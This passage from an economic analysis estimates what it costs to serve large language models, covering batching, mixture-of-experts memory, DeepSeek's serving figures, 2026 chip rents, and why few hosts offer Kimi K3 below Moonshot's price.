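To tell whether OpenAI's flagship prices rose with its costs, we need to know what it costs to run a very large model. Developers of closed models don't publish that figure, but engineers have described how serving works, and there are published measurements for open-weight models. In these sources, the cost per token of a single model varies more than tenfold, depending on how many customers share a machine, how quickly each gets an answer and what the operator pays for its chips.

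### How a model answers a request

The server splits the customer's text into tokens, which the model reads in a stage called prefill. Because the whole prompt is available from the start, the model can process thousands of tokens in parallel. Prefill time depends mainly on how fast the chips do arithmetic.

Writing the answer, or decoding, is slower than reading the prompt because the model produces one token at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chips have to fetch parameters from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. An output token therefore takes more machine time than an input token, which is one reason sellers charge more for output.

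As the model processes each token, it computes a set of numbers that later steps will need. The server keeps these in the chips' memory so that the model doesn't have to reread the whole conversation for each new token. This store, called the key-value (KV) cache, grows with every token the model reads or writes. If it takes up 70 kilobytes per token, a 5,000-token chat needs 0.35 gigabytes (GB), while an agent with a 100,000-token history needs 7 GB.

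After the model finishes its answer, the server can copy this state to cheaper memory or to a disk. If the customer's next request begins with the same text, the server loads the stored state and the model processes only the new text. Sellers offer this cached input at a discount. Cached tokens are cheap to serve but not free, because the state still has to stay in the chips' memory while the model writes.

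### Many customers on one machine

Fetching parameters takes the same time whether the chips use them for one customer or a thousand, so operators process many customers' requests together in a batch. Suppose each step, which writes one token for every customer in the batch, takes 20 milliseconds of fetching plus 0.05 milliseconds of arithmetic per customer.

| Customers in the batch | Time per step | Tokens per second for each customer | Tokens per second for the whole machine |
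|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 ms | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 25 ms | 40 | 4,000 |
| 1,000 | 70 ms | 14 | 14,300 |
| 10,000 | 520 ms | 2 | 19,200 |

The machine costs the same per hour in every row. With 100 customers, each token costs one-eightieth as much as with one customer, and customers barely notice the difference in speed. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 customers makes each one wait seven times as long but raises the machine's output by only a third, because the chips are already busy with arithmetic most of the time.

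Memory also limits the size of a batch, since every customer's state has to fit alongside the model. A machine with 300 GB to spare can hold 857 of the short chats above but only 42 of the agent sessions. Long agent sessions therefore cost more to serve than their arithmetic alone would suggest.

### Total and active parameters

A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into small groups called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Using only a few experts reduces the arithmetic per token, but the operator still has to keep all the parameters in memory because the router may pick any expert for the next token.

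The table shows three open-weight models of frontier size. Kimi K2.6 is an earlier model from Moonshot. The figures in the last column are for models stored at four bits, or half a byte, per parameter, a common way to save memory with a small loss of accuracy.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share | Memory for the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% | 500 GB |
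| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | 800 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | 1,400 GB |

Goedecke's estimate used a dense model with 70 billion parameters, which would take 35 GB in the same format. K3 does about one and a half times as much arithmetic per token as that model but needs forty times as much memory. K2.6 does less than half as much arithmetic as the dense model but needs fourteen times as much memory.

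Nvidia's H100, the standard data-centre chip of 2023 and 2024, has 80 GB of memory, so a machine with eight of them has 640 GB. K2.6 fits on one machine and leaves 140 GB for customers' conversations. V4-Pro needs two machines and K3 needs three. The newer B300 has 288 GB, so eight of them can hold K3 and leave about 900 GB free.

The design also makes batching harder. Suppose that at each stage of processing the model has 256 experts and the router sends each token to eight of them. With 32 customers in the batch, each expert receives one token on average, so the chips fetch an expert's parameters to process a single token. To give each expert 250 tokens at a time, the operator needs 8,000 customers, whereas a dense model would need 250. A large mixture of experts is therefore cheap per token only when it serves very many users at once.

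Operators can collect enough tokens for each expert by spreading the experts over many chips. Each chip then holds only a few experts and processes the tokens routed to them from every customer. This adds traffic because tokens have to travel between chips at every stage, and the links between separate machines are much slower than those inside one. DeepSeek has described its method for doing this across machines, and Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* credits that method with gains in both throughput and speed.

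### The cost formula

The cost of writing a million tokens depends on three quantities:

cost per million tokens = (machine's hourly price × 1,000,000) ÷ (tokens per hour at full load × utilisation)

A machine with eight chips at $2 an hour each costs $16 an hour. If it writes 14,800 tokens a second, it writes 53.28 million an hour, so a million tokens cost $16 ÷ 53.28, or $0.30. If customers use only a tenth of its capacity, the machine still costs $16 an hour but writes 5.3 million tokens, and the cost rises to $3 per million.

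Renting a chip could cost far more than $2 an hour in late 2026. According to TMTPost's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, SemiAnalysis put SpaceX's price for an Nvidia Blackwell chip at $10 to $12 an hour in November, about the same as Anthropic and Google were paying for large orders. The last column uses $12 an hour.

| Utilisation | Cost per million tokens, chips at $2 an hour | Cost per million tokens, chips at $12 an hour |
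|---|---|---|
| 100% | $0.30 | $1.80 |
| 50% | $0.60 | $3.60 |
| 25% | $1.20 | $7.21 |
| 10% | $3.00 | $18.02 |

Both columns assume 14,800 tokens a second, a figure from an older chip. A Blackwell chip at $12 costs the same per token as the older one at $2 if it produces six times as many tokens a second. The 17-fold gain Nishball and colleagues measured would cut the $1.80 to about $0.11.

Estimates that look incompatible often come from different inputs to this formula. Rolfes's estimate of $7 per million output tokens matches the cost of running the example machine with $12 chips busy about a quarter of the time, or with $2 chips busy 4% of the time. Chip price, speed and utilisation determine almost all of the cost per token, so an estimate that omits them is hard to compare with others.

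### DeepSeek's figures for one day in 2025

The figure of 14,800 tokens a second comes from data that DeepSeek published in early 2025, covering 24 hours of serving V3 and R1, both somewhat below frontier size. Each machine had eight H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that DeepSeek used an average of 226.75 machines, which at $2 per chip per hour comes to $87,072 a day.

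Each machine read about 73,700 tokens a second, including cached ones, or wrote about 14,800. Atlas Cloud gives the day's totals as 608 billion input tokens, 342 billion of them from the cache, and 168 billion output tokens. Dividing the totals by the speeds gives about 95 machines reading and 131 writing, which together agree with the average DeepSeek reported. The day's costs and theoretical revenue divide roughly as follows.

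| | Tokens | Machines | Computing cost | Revenue at R1's list prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 608 billion | 95 | $37,000 | $194,000 |
| Writing | 168 billion | 131 | $50,000 | $368,000 |
| Total | 776 billion | 227 | $87,000 | $562,000 |

Reading input took more than 40% of the computing. DeepSeek spent $0.30 to write each million tokens, or $0.52 with the reading included. Goedecke's estimate leaves out the cost of reading.

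The theoretical profit, 545% of the cost, equals 85% of revenue. This assumes that every user paid R1's full price. DeepSeek's real income was much lower because V3 was cheaper than R1, DeepSeek gave night-time discounts, and people who used its website and app paid nothing. It needed 15.5% of the theoretical revenue to cover its computing costs, but it did not say how much it received.

The low cost depended on serving many customers at once. Each customer received 20 to 22 tokens a second, so a machine generating 14,800 tokens a second was serving about 700 customers, and the whole service about 93,000. The model used an average of 4,989 tokens of stored text for each token it generated. At the 70 kilobytes per token assumed earlier, the stored state for 700 customers takes up about 250 GB. R1 needs another 671 GB at one byte per parameter, which is more than one machine's memory, so DeepSeek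 could fit those customers in only by spreading the experts over many machines.

DeepSeek averaged about 8,600 output tokens a second per machine, including the machines that were processing input. That is about thirty times the 290 that Yang You's figures implied on similar chips. Some of the difference may come from Yang You's assumptions, and the rest from fewer customers and less refined software.

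DeepSeek also lowered its serving bill by moving some machines to research and training at night, when demand fell. It used 278 machines at peak hours, and keeping all of them on serving all day would have raised the bill by 23%, to $106,752. A company with no research to run at night pays for the idle machines.

### Speed and cost

DeepSeek's customers received only 21 tokens a second. At that speed a 1,000-token answer takes 48 seconds, and a reasoning model may write many times that number of tokens before it replies. An operator can speed things up by putting fewer customers in each batch, but then fewer customers share the cost of the machine.

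*Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025), written for Epoch AI, analyzes this trade-off with a mathematical model. The model accounts for how fast a group of chips can do arithmetic, read memory and send each other data, and for how long each message takes to arrive. For a given language model, it searches through batch sizes and ways of dividing the work among the chips to find the fastest possible service at each cost per token. An operator on the resulting curve can increase speed only by paying more per token or by using better chips or software.

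SemiAnalysis has measured points on such curves for V4-Pro with its *InferenceX* benchmark, which began as InferenceMAX in 2025. The benchmark runs open-weight models on hundreds of chips with widely used open-source software and repeats the tests as the software changes (Patel, Quilici and Shan 2026, *InferenceX v2*). The next table shows results for Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips connected by fast links. Each request had about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens.

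SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* gives the cost per million tokens, counting input and output together. The last two columns multiply this by nine, the factor for this mix, to give the cost per million output tokens, including the cost of processing the input. The owner's cost per chip, $1.86 an hour, is SemiAnalysis's estimate for a very large cloud company.

| Requests at once | Cost per million tokens of all kinds | Per million output tokens, chips owned at $1.86 an hour | Per million output tokens, chips rented at $10 an hour |
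|---|---|---|---|
| About 9,943 | $0.057 | $0.51 | $2.76 |
| About 1,815 | $0.085 | $0.77 | $4.11 |
| About 41 | $0.989 | $8.90 | $47.85 |

Cutting the number of requests from 9,943 to 1,815 raises the cost by half. A further cut to 41 raises it almost twelvefold. A seller that offers a fast mode at twice the normal price, as Anthropic does with Opus 5.5, can therefore keep or widen its margin if the faster setting is in the range where cost rises slowly, but would lose money where it rises steeply.

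The table is also consistent with Rolfes's $7, as the cost of a fast service on owned chips or a moderately crowded one on rented chips, and with a cost of 50 cents for the same model on the same rack.

If costs rise in proportion to active parameters, the cheapest setting would cost about $0.34 per million output tokens for K2.6 and $1.09 for K3 on owned chips, or $1.80 and $5.85 at $10 an hour. These figures are rough, and K3 probably costs more than this scaling implies because it leaves less memory for conversations and sends its tokens between more chips.

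### Why the largest models need whole racks

Eight chips in one machine can exchange data quickly, but a very large mixture of experts works best when spread over more than eight. Signal65's *From Dense to Mixture of Experts*, an analyst firm's reading of InferenceMAX results from December 2025, found that eight-chip machines from both Nvidia and AMD reached a performance ceiling when they ran R1 across several machines, because the chips spent too long waiting for each other's data. The GB200 rack, with fast links between all 72 chips, delivered up to 28 times the performance of AMD's MI355X. It cost nearly twice as much per chip-hour, so its cost per token was as little as a fifteenth of the alternatives'. These figures are for the most favourable case, in which customers wanted fast answers from a reasoning model.

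Other measurements give a smaller gap. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* compares a machine of eight B300s with a GB300 rack, which has 72 chips of the same generation. SemiAnalysis estimates that each chip costs $2.26 an hour to own in the eight-chip machine and $2.31 in the rack.

| Tokens per second for each customer | Eight B300s, per million tokens | GB300 rack, per million tokens |
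|---|---|---|
| 95 | $0.08 | $0.05 |
| 167 | $0.37 | $0.14 |
| 240 | $0.65 | $0.67 |

The rack is cheaper at ordinary speeds. Its cost advantage is largest at 167 tokens a second and disappears by 240, because only small batches can run that fast and pooling so few customers' tokens across 72 chips gains little.

R1 also allows a comparison with DeepSeek's own figures. At DeepSeek's speeds and $2 a chip-hour, a mix of eight input tokens to one output token would have cost about $0.09 per million. The GB300 rack serves the same mix for $0.05 per million while generating each customer's output more than four times as fast. The true improvement is probably larger, because more than half of DeepSeek's input came from the cache, which reduced the computation it needed.

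SemiAnalysis's tests of V4-Pro on agent work, where long histories make the batches smaller, show the same pattern. At the cheapest setting, the GB300 rack handled about 530 requests at once at $0.009 per million tokens, while eight B300s handled 12 at $0.037. At the fastest setting, the rack handled only one request at a time and cost $0.179 per million tokens, compared with $0.121 for the eight B300s. A rack is the cheapest way to serve a frontier-size model when hundreds of customers use it simultaneously, but a poor choice for an operator with only a handful.

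SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* puts the cost of serving V4-Pro at $0.011 per million tokens on both B300s and the GB300 rack when each customer gets 50 tokens a second. This isn't directly comparable to V4-Pro's output price of $1.98 to $3.96 per million tokens, because most tokens in agent work are input that the server has already processed. If output made up 1% of the tokens, about the share that Artificial Analysis found in its tests of Fable 5.2, the cost would be $1.10 per million output tokens, including the cost of processing the input.

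High speed raises the cost of serving a large model much more than that of a smaller one. In SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*, at 200 tokens a second for each customer, V4-Pro cost $1.41 per million tokens on eight B300s, while MiniMax M3, with 428 billion parameters, cost $0.156. V4-Pro cost nine times as much with less than four times as many parameters. In tests of long agent sessions, no machine reached that speed with V4-Pro, and none of those that SemiAnalysis tried with Kimi K3 did either. A developer may do better with its own software, but the published results include no frontier-size model served both fast and cheaply.

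### Chip rents in 2026

The numerator of the formula is the machine's hourly price, which rose steeply in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 38%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, even though Nvidia launched the chip in 2022. Customers who rented by the hour could hardly find any chips. By mid-October the average transaction price was $2.74 an hour and the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

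CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips, benefited from the shortage. It said on 17 September that it had kept signing customers at higher prices since the end of June (Insider Monkey, *CoreWeave (CRWV) Is Charging More for AI Compute, and Customers Keep Paying*). Its chief executive, Mike Intrator, told investors that customers were already competing for more than 130,000 chips whose contracts end in 2027 (24/7 Wall St., *CoreWeave's 130,000 GPUs Rolling Off Contract in 2027 Are Already Spoken For*, 2026).

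CoreWeave's prices depend heavily on how long the customer commits. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared contracts by the yearly payment per megawatt of power. If a chip uses two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and the rest of the machine, a megawatt runs 500 chips, which provide 4.38 million chip-hours a year.

| Contract | Length | Yearly price per megawatt | Implied price per chip-hour |
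|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave's short contracts in 2026 | 3 to 6 months | About $40 million | About $9.10 |
| IREN's recent contracts | 3 years | Over $20 million | Over $4.60 |
| Nvidia's contract with IREN | 5 years | $18.2 to $18.7 million | About $4.20 |
| IREN's contract with Microsoft | 5 years | $9.7 million | About $2.20 |

IREN also rents out data-centre capacity. The implied prices depend on the two-kilowatt assumption, and the contracts cover different chips, but the highest price is about four times the lowest. CoreWeave's public list prices fall between them. CloudZero, which sells software for tracking cloud spending, reports those prices as $49.24 an hour for eight H100s and $68.80 for eight B200s, or $6.16 and $8.60 per chip, with negotiated discounts of up to 60%.

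Higher rent doesn't necessarily make tokens more expensive, because the same chip can produce more of them as software improves. SemiAnalysis found that serving DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash on B300s cost 56% less than in its 2 October test. It held the price of the chip constant, so each chip was producing about 2.3 times as many tokens. If H100s had improved as much while their rent rose from $1.70 to $2.35, the example machine's cost per million output tokens would have fallen from $0.26 to about $0.16.

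A host that paid $2.20 a chip-hour under a five-year contract and had to replace it with a short CoreWeave contract at $9.10 would need about four times as many tokens from each chip to keep its cost per token level. A new generation of chips could achieve that, but software alone would have to bring larger gains than it did on V4.1 Flash. Token prices could therefore fall for years and then stop falling, or rise, with no change in anyone's margin.

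In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took delivery of $5.0 billion worth of short-term computing that cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts, according to the amended prospectus quoted in *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). Anthropic said that this extra computing partly offset its efficiency gains and reduced its revenue per dollar of computing compared with the previous quarter.

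Rents began to fall in November. SpaceX cut its price for Blackwell chips in small clusters from $15 to $15.50 an hour to between $10 and $12. In an index of actual transactions from the data company Ornn, the B300 rented for $10.87 an hour, down 24% from mid-October, and the H200 for $6.53, down 16% from its peak on 11 November, according to SpaceX资讯 (2026), in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more memory, but this price is more than double the $2.74 for an H100, which suggests that the two indexes cover different kinds of deal. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, which SpaceX was offering to new customers for early 2027 at about $5 an hour.

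It is hard to say what serving a model costs, because renting chips costs much more than owning them. SemiAnalysis estimates that a B300 costs a very large cloud company $2.26 an hour to own, about a fifth of Ornn's rental price. If a developer that owns its chips spends $0.50 to serve a million tokens, a competitor renting the same chips at Ornn's price spends about $2.40. The developer's accounts will show a cost of $0.50, although it could have earned nearly five times that by renting the chips out. It matters to competitors whether the developer's low cost comes from good engineering or from buying chips early.

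Musk said on 28 November that SpaceX's average GPU rental price was still rising, because tightly connected clusters were getting more expensive, while deployments of about 5,000 chips or fewer were getting cheaper (EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026)). A host needs only a small deployment to offer Kimi K3, so by Musk's account it was paying less than in October. But K3 needs at least eight B300s, which would cost about $87 an hour at Ornn's price, or $63,000 a month, whether they served 500 customers at once or none.

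## Who hosts the largest open-weight models, and why so few do it cheaply

A machine that can run Kimi K3 costs about $60,000 a month, a small sum for a company that sells computing. Yet K3 has only ten or fifteen hosts, and hardly any of them charges less than Moonshot. If serving were cheap, more hosts would enter and competition would lower prices, so the shortage of cheap hosts suggests that very large models cost far more to serve than token prices imply. This argument holds only if hosts really are few and expensive, and if high serving costs are the reason.

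### How many hosts there are

Closed models have no independent hosts because their developers keep the weights private, so the lack of cheap hosts isn't evidence of what these models cost to run.

Counts of the providers hosting an open-weight model vary by source. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, found seven providers of Kimi K3 on OpenRouter on 27 July, the day Moonshot released the weights. By November there were more than 15, according to *Kimi K3* (2026), a guide from DeepInfra, an American host that sells the model. In mid-November Artificial Analysis was measuring the speed of nine providers, including Moonshot. Artificial Analysis's own page, *Kimi K3*, gives a total of 11.

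Moonshot's earlier models each have about one trillion parameters. K2.6 had nine reported hosts in June 2026. K2 0905, a version from September 2025, is down to one host, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2 0905*. The other counts in the table come from LLM Reference, which tracks model prices, and AIGazine's *Kimi K2.5 now live on 8 API providers*.

| Model, oldest first | Total parameters | Providers | Counted by |
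|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 3 | LLM Reference |
| Kimi K2 0905 | 1 trillion | 1 | Artificial Analysis |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | 7 | LLM Reference |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 8 | AIGazine |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 11 | Artificial Analysis |

The counts are rough. Some include the developer's own service, and the three providers of K2 are Amazon, Google and OpenRouter, which is a marketplace rather than a host. But Artificial Analysis counted both K2 0905 and K3, and K3 has eleven times as many providers even though it is nearly three times as large, so size can't be the main factor in how many companies host a model.

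K3's ten hosts have not started a price war, though two sellers of the same product should be enough to start one. Of the eight independent hosts in the speed tests, seven charge the same as Moonshot, $3 for input and $15 for output. The eighth, Makora, charges $1 for input but the same $15 for output. DeepInfra, which was not in the tests, charges 5% less than Moonshot on every rate. So K3 has a fair number of hosts, and the main thing to explain is why they don't sell it for less.

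### The smallest installation that works

A host has to fit the whole model in its chips' memory to serve it. K3 needs 1.4 terabytes at four bits per parameter, and the file Moonshot published is 1.56 terabytes. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, Moonshot stores most of the model at four bits but keeps some parts, including the attention layers and the part that reads images, in a more precise format.

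HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Deploying Kimi K3 on AWS* reproduces a guide by engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, to running K3 on a single machine with eight Nvidia B300 chips. The chips have 2.3 terabytes of memory in total, which leaves about 740 gigabytes for customers' conversations once K3 is loaded. That is enough for about 105 agents at once, using the earlier assumption of 7 gigabytes for an agent with a 100,000-token history. The machine can probably fit more, because Moonshot designed most of K3's attention layers to store less for long texts.

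Moonshot recommends running the model on at least 64 chips. Eight can run it, but not cheaply. In the SemiAnalysis tests of agent work described earlier, V4-Pro cost about a quarter as much per token on the 72-chip rack as on eight B300s.

The table compares these installations with one for a dense model of 70 billion parameters, which fits on one chip. It assumes a rent of $10 per chip-hour and a 730-hour month.

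| Installation | Chips | Rent per month |
|---|---|---|
| 70-billion-parameter model | 1 | $7,300 |
| K3, smallest machine that holds it | 8 | $58,400 |
| K3, one rack | 72 | $525,600 |

A start-up can try out the small model for the cost of an employee, while a rack for K3 costs $6.3 million a year. The cost of the rack keeps out hobbyists and very small companies, which should mean more companies host small models than large ones.

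Memory requirements are a weak explanation for why so few inference companies host the largest models. DeepInfra just raised $107 million. Renting eight chips for a year would take less than 1% of that, and renting a rack about 6%. If memory were the main obstacle, K3 should also have fewer hosts than K2.5, which needs about a third as much memory, but it doesn't.

### Filling the rack

Paying for a rack is easier than finding enough customers for it. At K3's list prices, a million tokens in the usual 7:2:1 mix of cached input, input and output bring in $2.31. To cover the rent, the host has to sell:

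$525,600 ÷ $2.31 = about 228,000 million tokens, or 228 billion a month

That is 87,000 tokens a second, day and night. The agent request priced earlier costs 4.8 cents at K3's rates, so the host needs about 11 million such requests a month, or about 11,000 people each making 50 requests a day for 20 working days.

A rack can handle more than that. SemiAnalysis' result for V4-Pro, with about 1,815 simultaneous requests, equals roughly 1.15 trillion tokens a month. K3 uses 2.1 times as many active parameters, so if throughput falls in proportion, the same rack would serve about 540 billion K3 tokens a month. The next table uses that estimate, which could easily be wrong by a third in either direction.

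| Tokens sold in the month | Share of capacity | Cost per million tokens | Host's result at $2.31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | 9% | $10.51 | −$410,000 |
| 228 billion | 42% | $2.31 | $0 |
| 540 billion | 100% | $0.97 | +$722,000 |

A host with few customers pays more than four times the list price to produce each million tokens, while a host with a full rack pays less than half the list price. Entering the market can therefore be expensive even where each token is cheap, just as building a railway is expensive but carrying one more passenger costs very little.

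No host keeps a rack full all month, because customers don't send requests evenly. If the busiest hour brings twice the average traffic and the host wants to serve everyone, it can use at most half its capacity on average. A break-even point of 42% is uncomfortably close to that limit. DeepSeek uses its spare machines for research at night, but a company that only hosts models can't do that.

The number of hosts then depends on total demand. Suppose customers buy 2 trillion K3 tokens a month from independent hosts, split equally, and each host rents one rack. Eight hosts would each sell 250 billion tokens and make a small profit. With a ninth, each would sell about 222 billion and lose money. The market can therefore support only eight hosts, even though a full rack produces tokens for less than half their price.

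If traffic limits the number of hosts, they should gather around the model customers want most and drop the others, however large or small those models are. The Kimi host counts fit this well. Limited traffic also partly explains why hosts are reluctant to cut prices, since a host that barely covers its rent at $2.31 can't charge less without winning many new customers at once.

### The developer's own price

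Customers can buy an open-weight model from its developer, so a host that charges more has to offer something extra, such as speed. A developer with low prices can leave hosts little to earn, and DeepSeek is the usual example. According to The Decoder's *Kimi's open model K3 nears GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5*, K3 cost an average of $0.94 per task in Artificial Analysis' tests at its launch, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.04. At those prices, a host of V4-Pro would have had to handle about 23 times as many of those tasks to take in as much money as a host of K3, though V4-Pro does about half as much arithmetic per token.

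This explanation comes closest to implying that serving costs are high. If hosts stay away because they can't match the developer's price, their costs must be above it. But the developer's costs may still be below it, because a developer usually has more traffic for its own model than any host does, and the table above shows how much traffic affects costs. DeepSeek also stood to gain from a low price in other ways, such as by attracting users to its app.

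Moonshot's price for K3 is not especially low. The Decoder lists its previous model, K2.6, at $0.95 for input and $4 for output. K3's output price is 3.75 times as high and its input price 3.2 times as high, while it has 3.25 times as many active parameters. If cost per token rises in proportion to active parameters, Moonshot's pricing left hosts about as much room for profit on K3 as on K2.6. That may be why seven providers were selling K3 the day its weights came out.

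A low price from a model's developer doesn't always deter other hosts, either. Xiaomi, the Chinese electronics company, charges $0.43 per million input tokens and $0.87 per million output tokens for its model MiMo-V2.6-Pro. DeepInfra offers the same model for about 10% less.

### What the licences require

A company may have to pay to sell access to a model even if its weights are public. Moonshot's K2 licence let hosts sell access without paying, but required very large businesses to display the name "Kimi K2" in their products. The K3 licence, which Willison quotes, adds a condition for companies that sell access to models as a service. If such a company and its affiliates have had more than $20 million of revenue in any 12 consecutive months, it must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

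The threshold applies to all of a company's revenue, not just what it earns from K3. The Interconnected article *Kimi's tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud company that resells models is above it. Companies that run K3 for their own use don't need an agreement.

Moonshot wants up to 30% of the revenue that big cloud companies earn from K3, according to three people familiar with the talks quoted by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon* (2026). It has outlined similar terms to other large users, and some smaller cloud platforms have already signed similar agreements. The Chinese technology services company Chinasoft said in July that it had one, but did not disclose the revenue split.

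A 30% share leaves the host $1.62 of every $2.31. The rented rack then breaks even at 325 billion tokens a month instead of 228 billion, or 60% of its estimated capacity instead of 42%. A host with a full rack would have to charge at least $1.39 per million tokens to cover a cost of $0.97. The licence therefore raises the price of K3 without changing the computing cost, and part of what customers pay goes towards Moonshot's research.

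The licence is therefore a good explanation for why hosts are unwilling to undercut Moonshot. It explains less about the number of hosts, since K3 has more providers than K2.5 had, and K2.5 came with no such condition. Hosts below the threshold can sell K3 without paying anything, but a company with less than $20 million in revenue will struggle to find 11,000 heavy users.

Other Chinese developers have moved in the same direction. Reuters' sources said that Alibaba was seeking revenue-sharing agreements with major users of its new open model. MiniMax lets individuals use MiniMax-M1 freely, even in commercial products, but wants companies to ask permission first. According to TokenFeed's *MiniMax clarifies M1 license*, its chief executive said that a licence wouldn't always involve a fee and that the restrictions were aimed mainly at businesses that resell access. Companies can evidently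 reach terms with MiniMax, since Amazon sells access to three of its models through its Bedrock service, as HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Run MiniMax models on Amazon Bedrock* describes.

The reason for these restrictions counts against the idea that large models are too expensive to host. BestHub, a Chinese technology site, reports that developers imposed them because cloud companies such as Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance's Volcano Engine sold open-weight models in cheap subscription plans for programmers. The developers earned nothing from these plans and lost customers to them. Some of the plans may have been subsidised, as many Chinese token sales were, but developers would have no need to restrict hosts that couldn't compete with them.

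### A successor every few months

A host has to recover the cost of setting up a model before customers move on to a better one. Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July and began selling K3.1 Pro 88 days later. Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that the new model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' index, compared with 44 for K3, and that all its prices were a third lower. A host still selling K3 at $3 and $15 was then charging 50% more for a worse model.

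It couldn't switch immediately because Moonshot kept the new weights to itself for 12 days, as it had kept K3's for 11. During such periods, Moonshot can serve all the early demand if it has enough chips.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as K3 with much more post-training, the more targeted training that improves a model's skills after its main training. It should therefore run on the same machines as K3 with nearly the same software. But its lower price raises the number of tokens a host must sell to break even. At the new rates, a million tokens in the usual mix bring in $1.54, so a host has to sell 341 billion tokens a month from the rented rack, or 63% of its estimated capacity. If Moonshot takes 30% of the revenue on this model too, the host has to sell 488 billion, or 90% of capacity, which hardly any host could manage.

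The cost of engineering work is harder to recover when the next model has a new design. The guide by AWS engineers used a special version of vLLM, a popular program for serving models, because the standard version didn't support K3 yet. Suppose a host spends $300,000 to get such a model running well. That adds $25,000 a month to the rack's monthly rent of $525,600 if customers want the model for a year, but $100,000 a month, or 19%, if they want it for only three months.

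Moonshot's fast version may also take customers from other companies that host its models. In November, Nebius served K3 at 228 tokens a second and Moonshot at 47, so a host could offer more speed for the same price. Moonshot now sells a version of K3.1 Pro that it says is two to three times as fast, at twice the input and output rates.

Llama 3.1 405B is an earlier example. When Meta released this dense, 405-billion-parameter model in July 2024, it announced more than 25 partners that would offer its new Llama models from the first day, including the three big American clouds. At four bits per parameter, the model needs about 200 gigabytes of memory, a seventh of what K3 needs, but it does almost four times as much arithmetic for each token. Five months later, Meta released Llama 3.3 70B and said it performed about as well. A host could then offer similar answers with about a sixth of the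 arithmetic, and had little reason to keep running the bigger model.

In this case the cost of serving mattered, because a much cheaper model could do the same job. Cost probably doesn't explain why hosts dropped the older Kimi models. K2 0905 does as much arithmetic per token as K2.5, so its hosts presumably left because customers did. According to LLM Reference, Moonshot itself stopped offering the K2 series on 25 May 2026, less than a year after its launch, and told customers to use K2.6.

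### Scarce chips

Even a host with plenty of customers needs chips, which were hard to get in 2026. According to the AWS guide, customers must reserve the eight-chip B300 machine in advance, through a plan for a fixed amount of capacity or for a set period. Moonshot was also short of computing capacity, and Interconnected argues that the revenue-sharing agreements let Moonshot earn something from demand it can't meet.

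Scarcity affects hosts that own their chips as well as those that rent them. SemiAnalysis estimates that owning a chip costs $2.31 an hour. At that rate, a host spends about $121,000 a month on a rack and breaks even at 53 billion K3 tokens. But it could rent out the same rack for $525,600 a month, so it has to sell more than 228 billion tokens before serving K3 earns more than renting out the rack. While rents are this high, a sensible owner won't price K3 near its own costs, and may not serve K3 at all.

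High rents make tokens expensive to produce for now. Rents depend on chip supply and demand, while the number of chips K3 needs stays the same. If rack rents halved, the break-even point would also halve, to 114 billion tokens, leaving room for about twice as many hosts. If chip scarcity is the main reason there are so few cheap hosts, the fall in rents that began in November should bring more hosts and some price cuts in 2027. If prices stay at Moonshot's level despite lower rents, the revenue share is the more likely cause.

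### Sanctions and security

The large American clouds are the main way big companies buy models, but they were not among K3's hosts when its weights came out. In February 2026 Amazon had added six open-weight models to Bedrock in one day, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026). All six were Chinese and one of them, Kimi K2.5, has a trillion parameters, so Amazon was then willing to host Chinese models and models of that size.

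By July the licence had changed, so Amazon needed a contract with Moonshot. The American government's attitude had also changed. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot of secretly training K3 on the output of Anthropic's Fable model. According to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026), he also accused it of obtaining servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and using such chips in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said a day earlier that sanctions were possible. Moonshot denied that K3's performance came from distillation and credited changes to the model's design.

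The contract makes those threats more serious for a host. Interconnected says that a company which only downloads published weights may not be doing business with the developer in any legal sense. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, has argued that a court might treat the download as an exempt transfer of information, which the government couldn't easily forbid. But a company that signs a revenue-sharing agreement with Moonshot clearly is doing business with it, and would have to stop if the Treasury put Moonshot on a sanctions list. The Commerce Department could also invoke a rarely used rule to block technology transactions with companies from countries it regards as adversaries.

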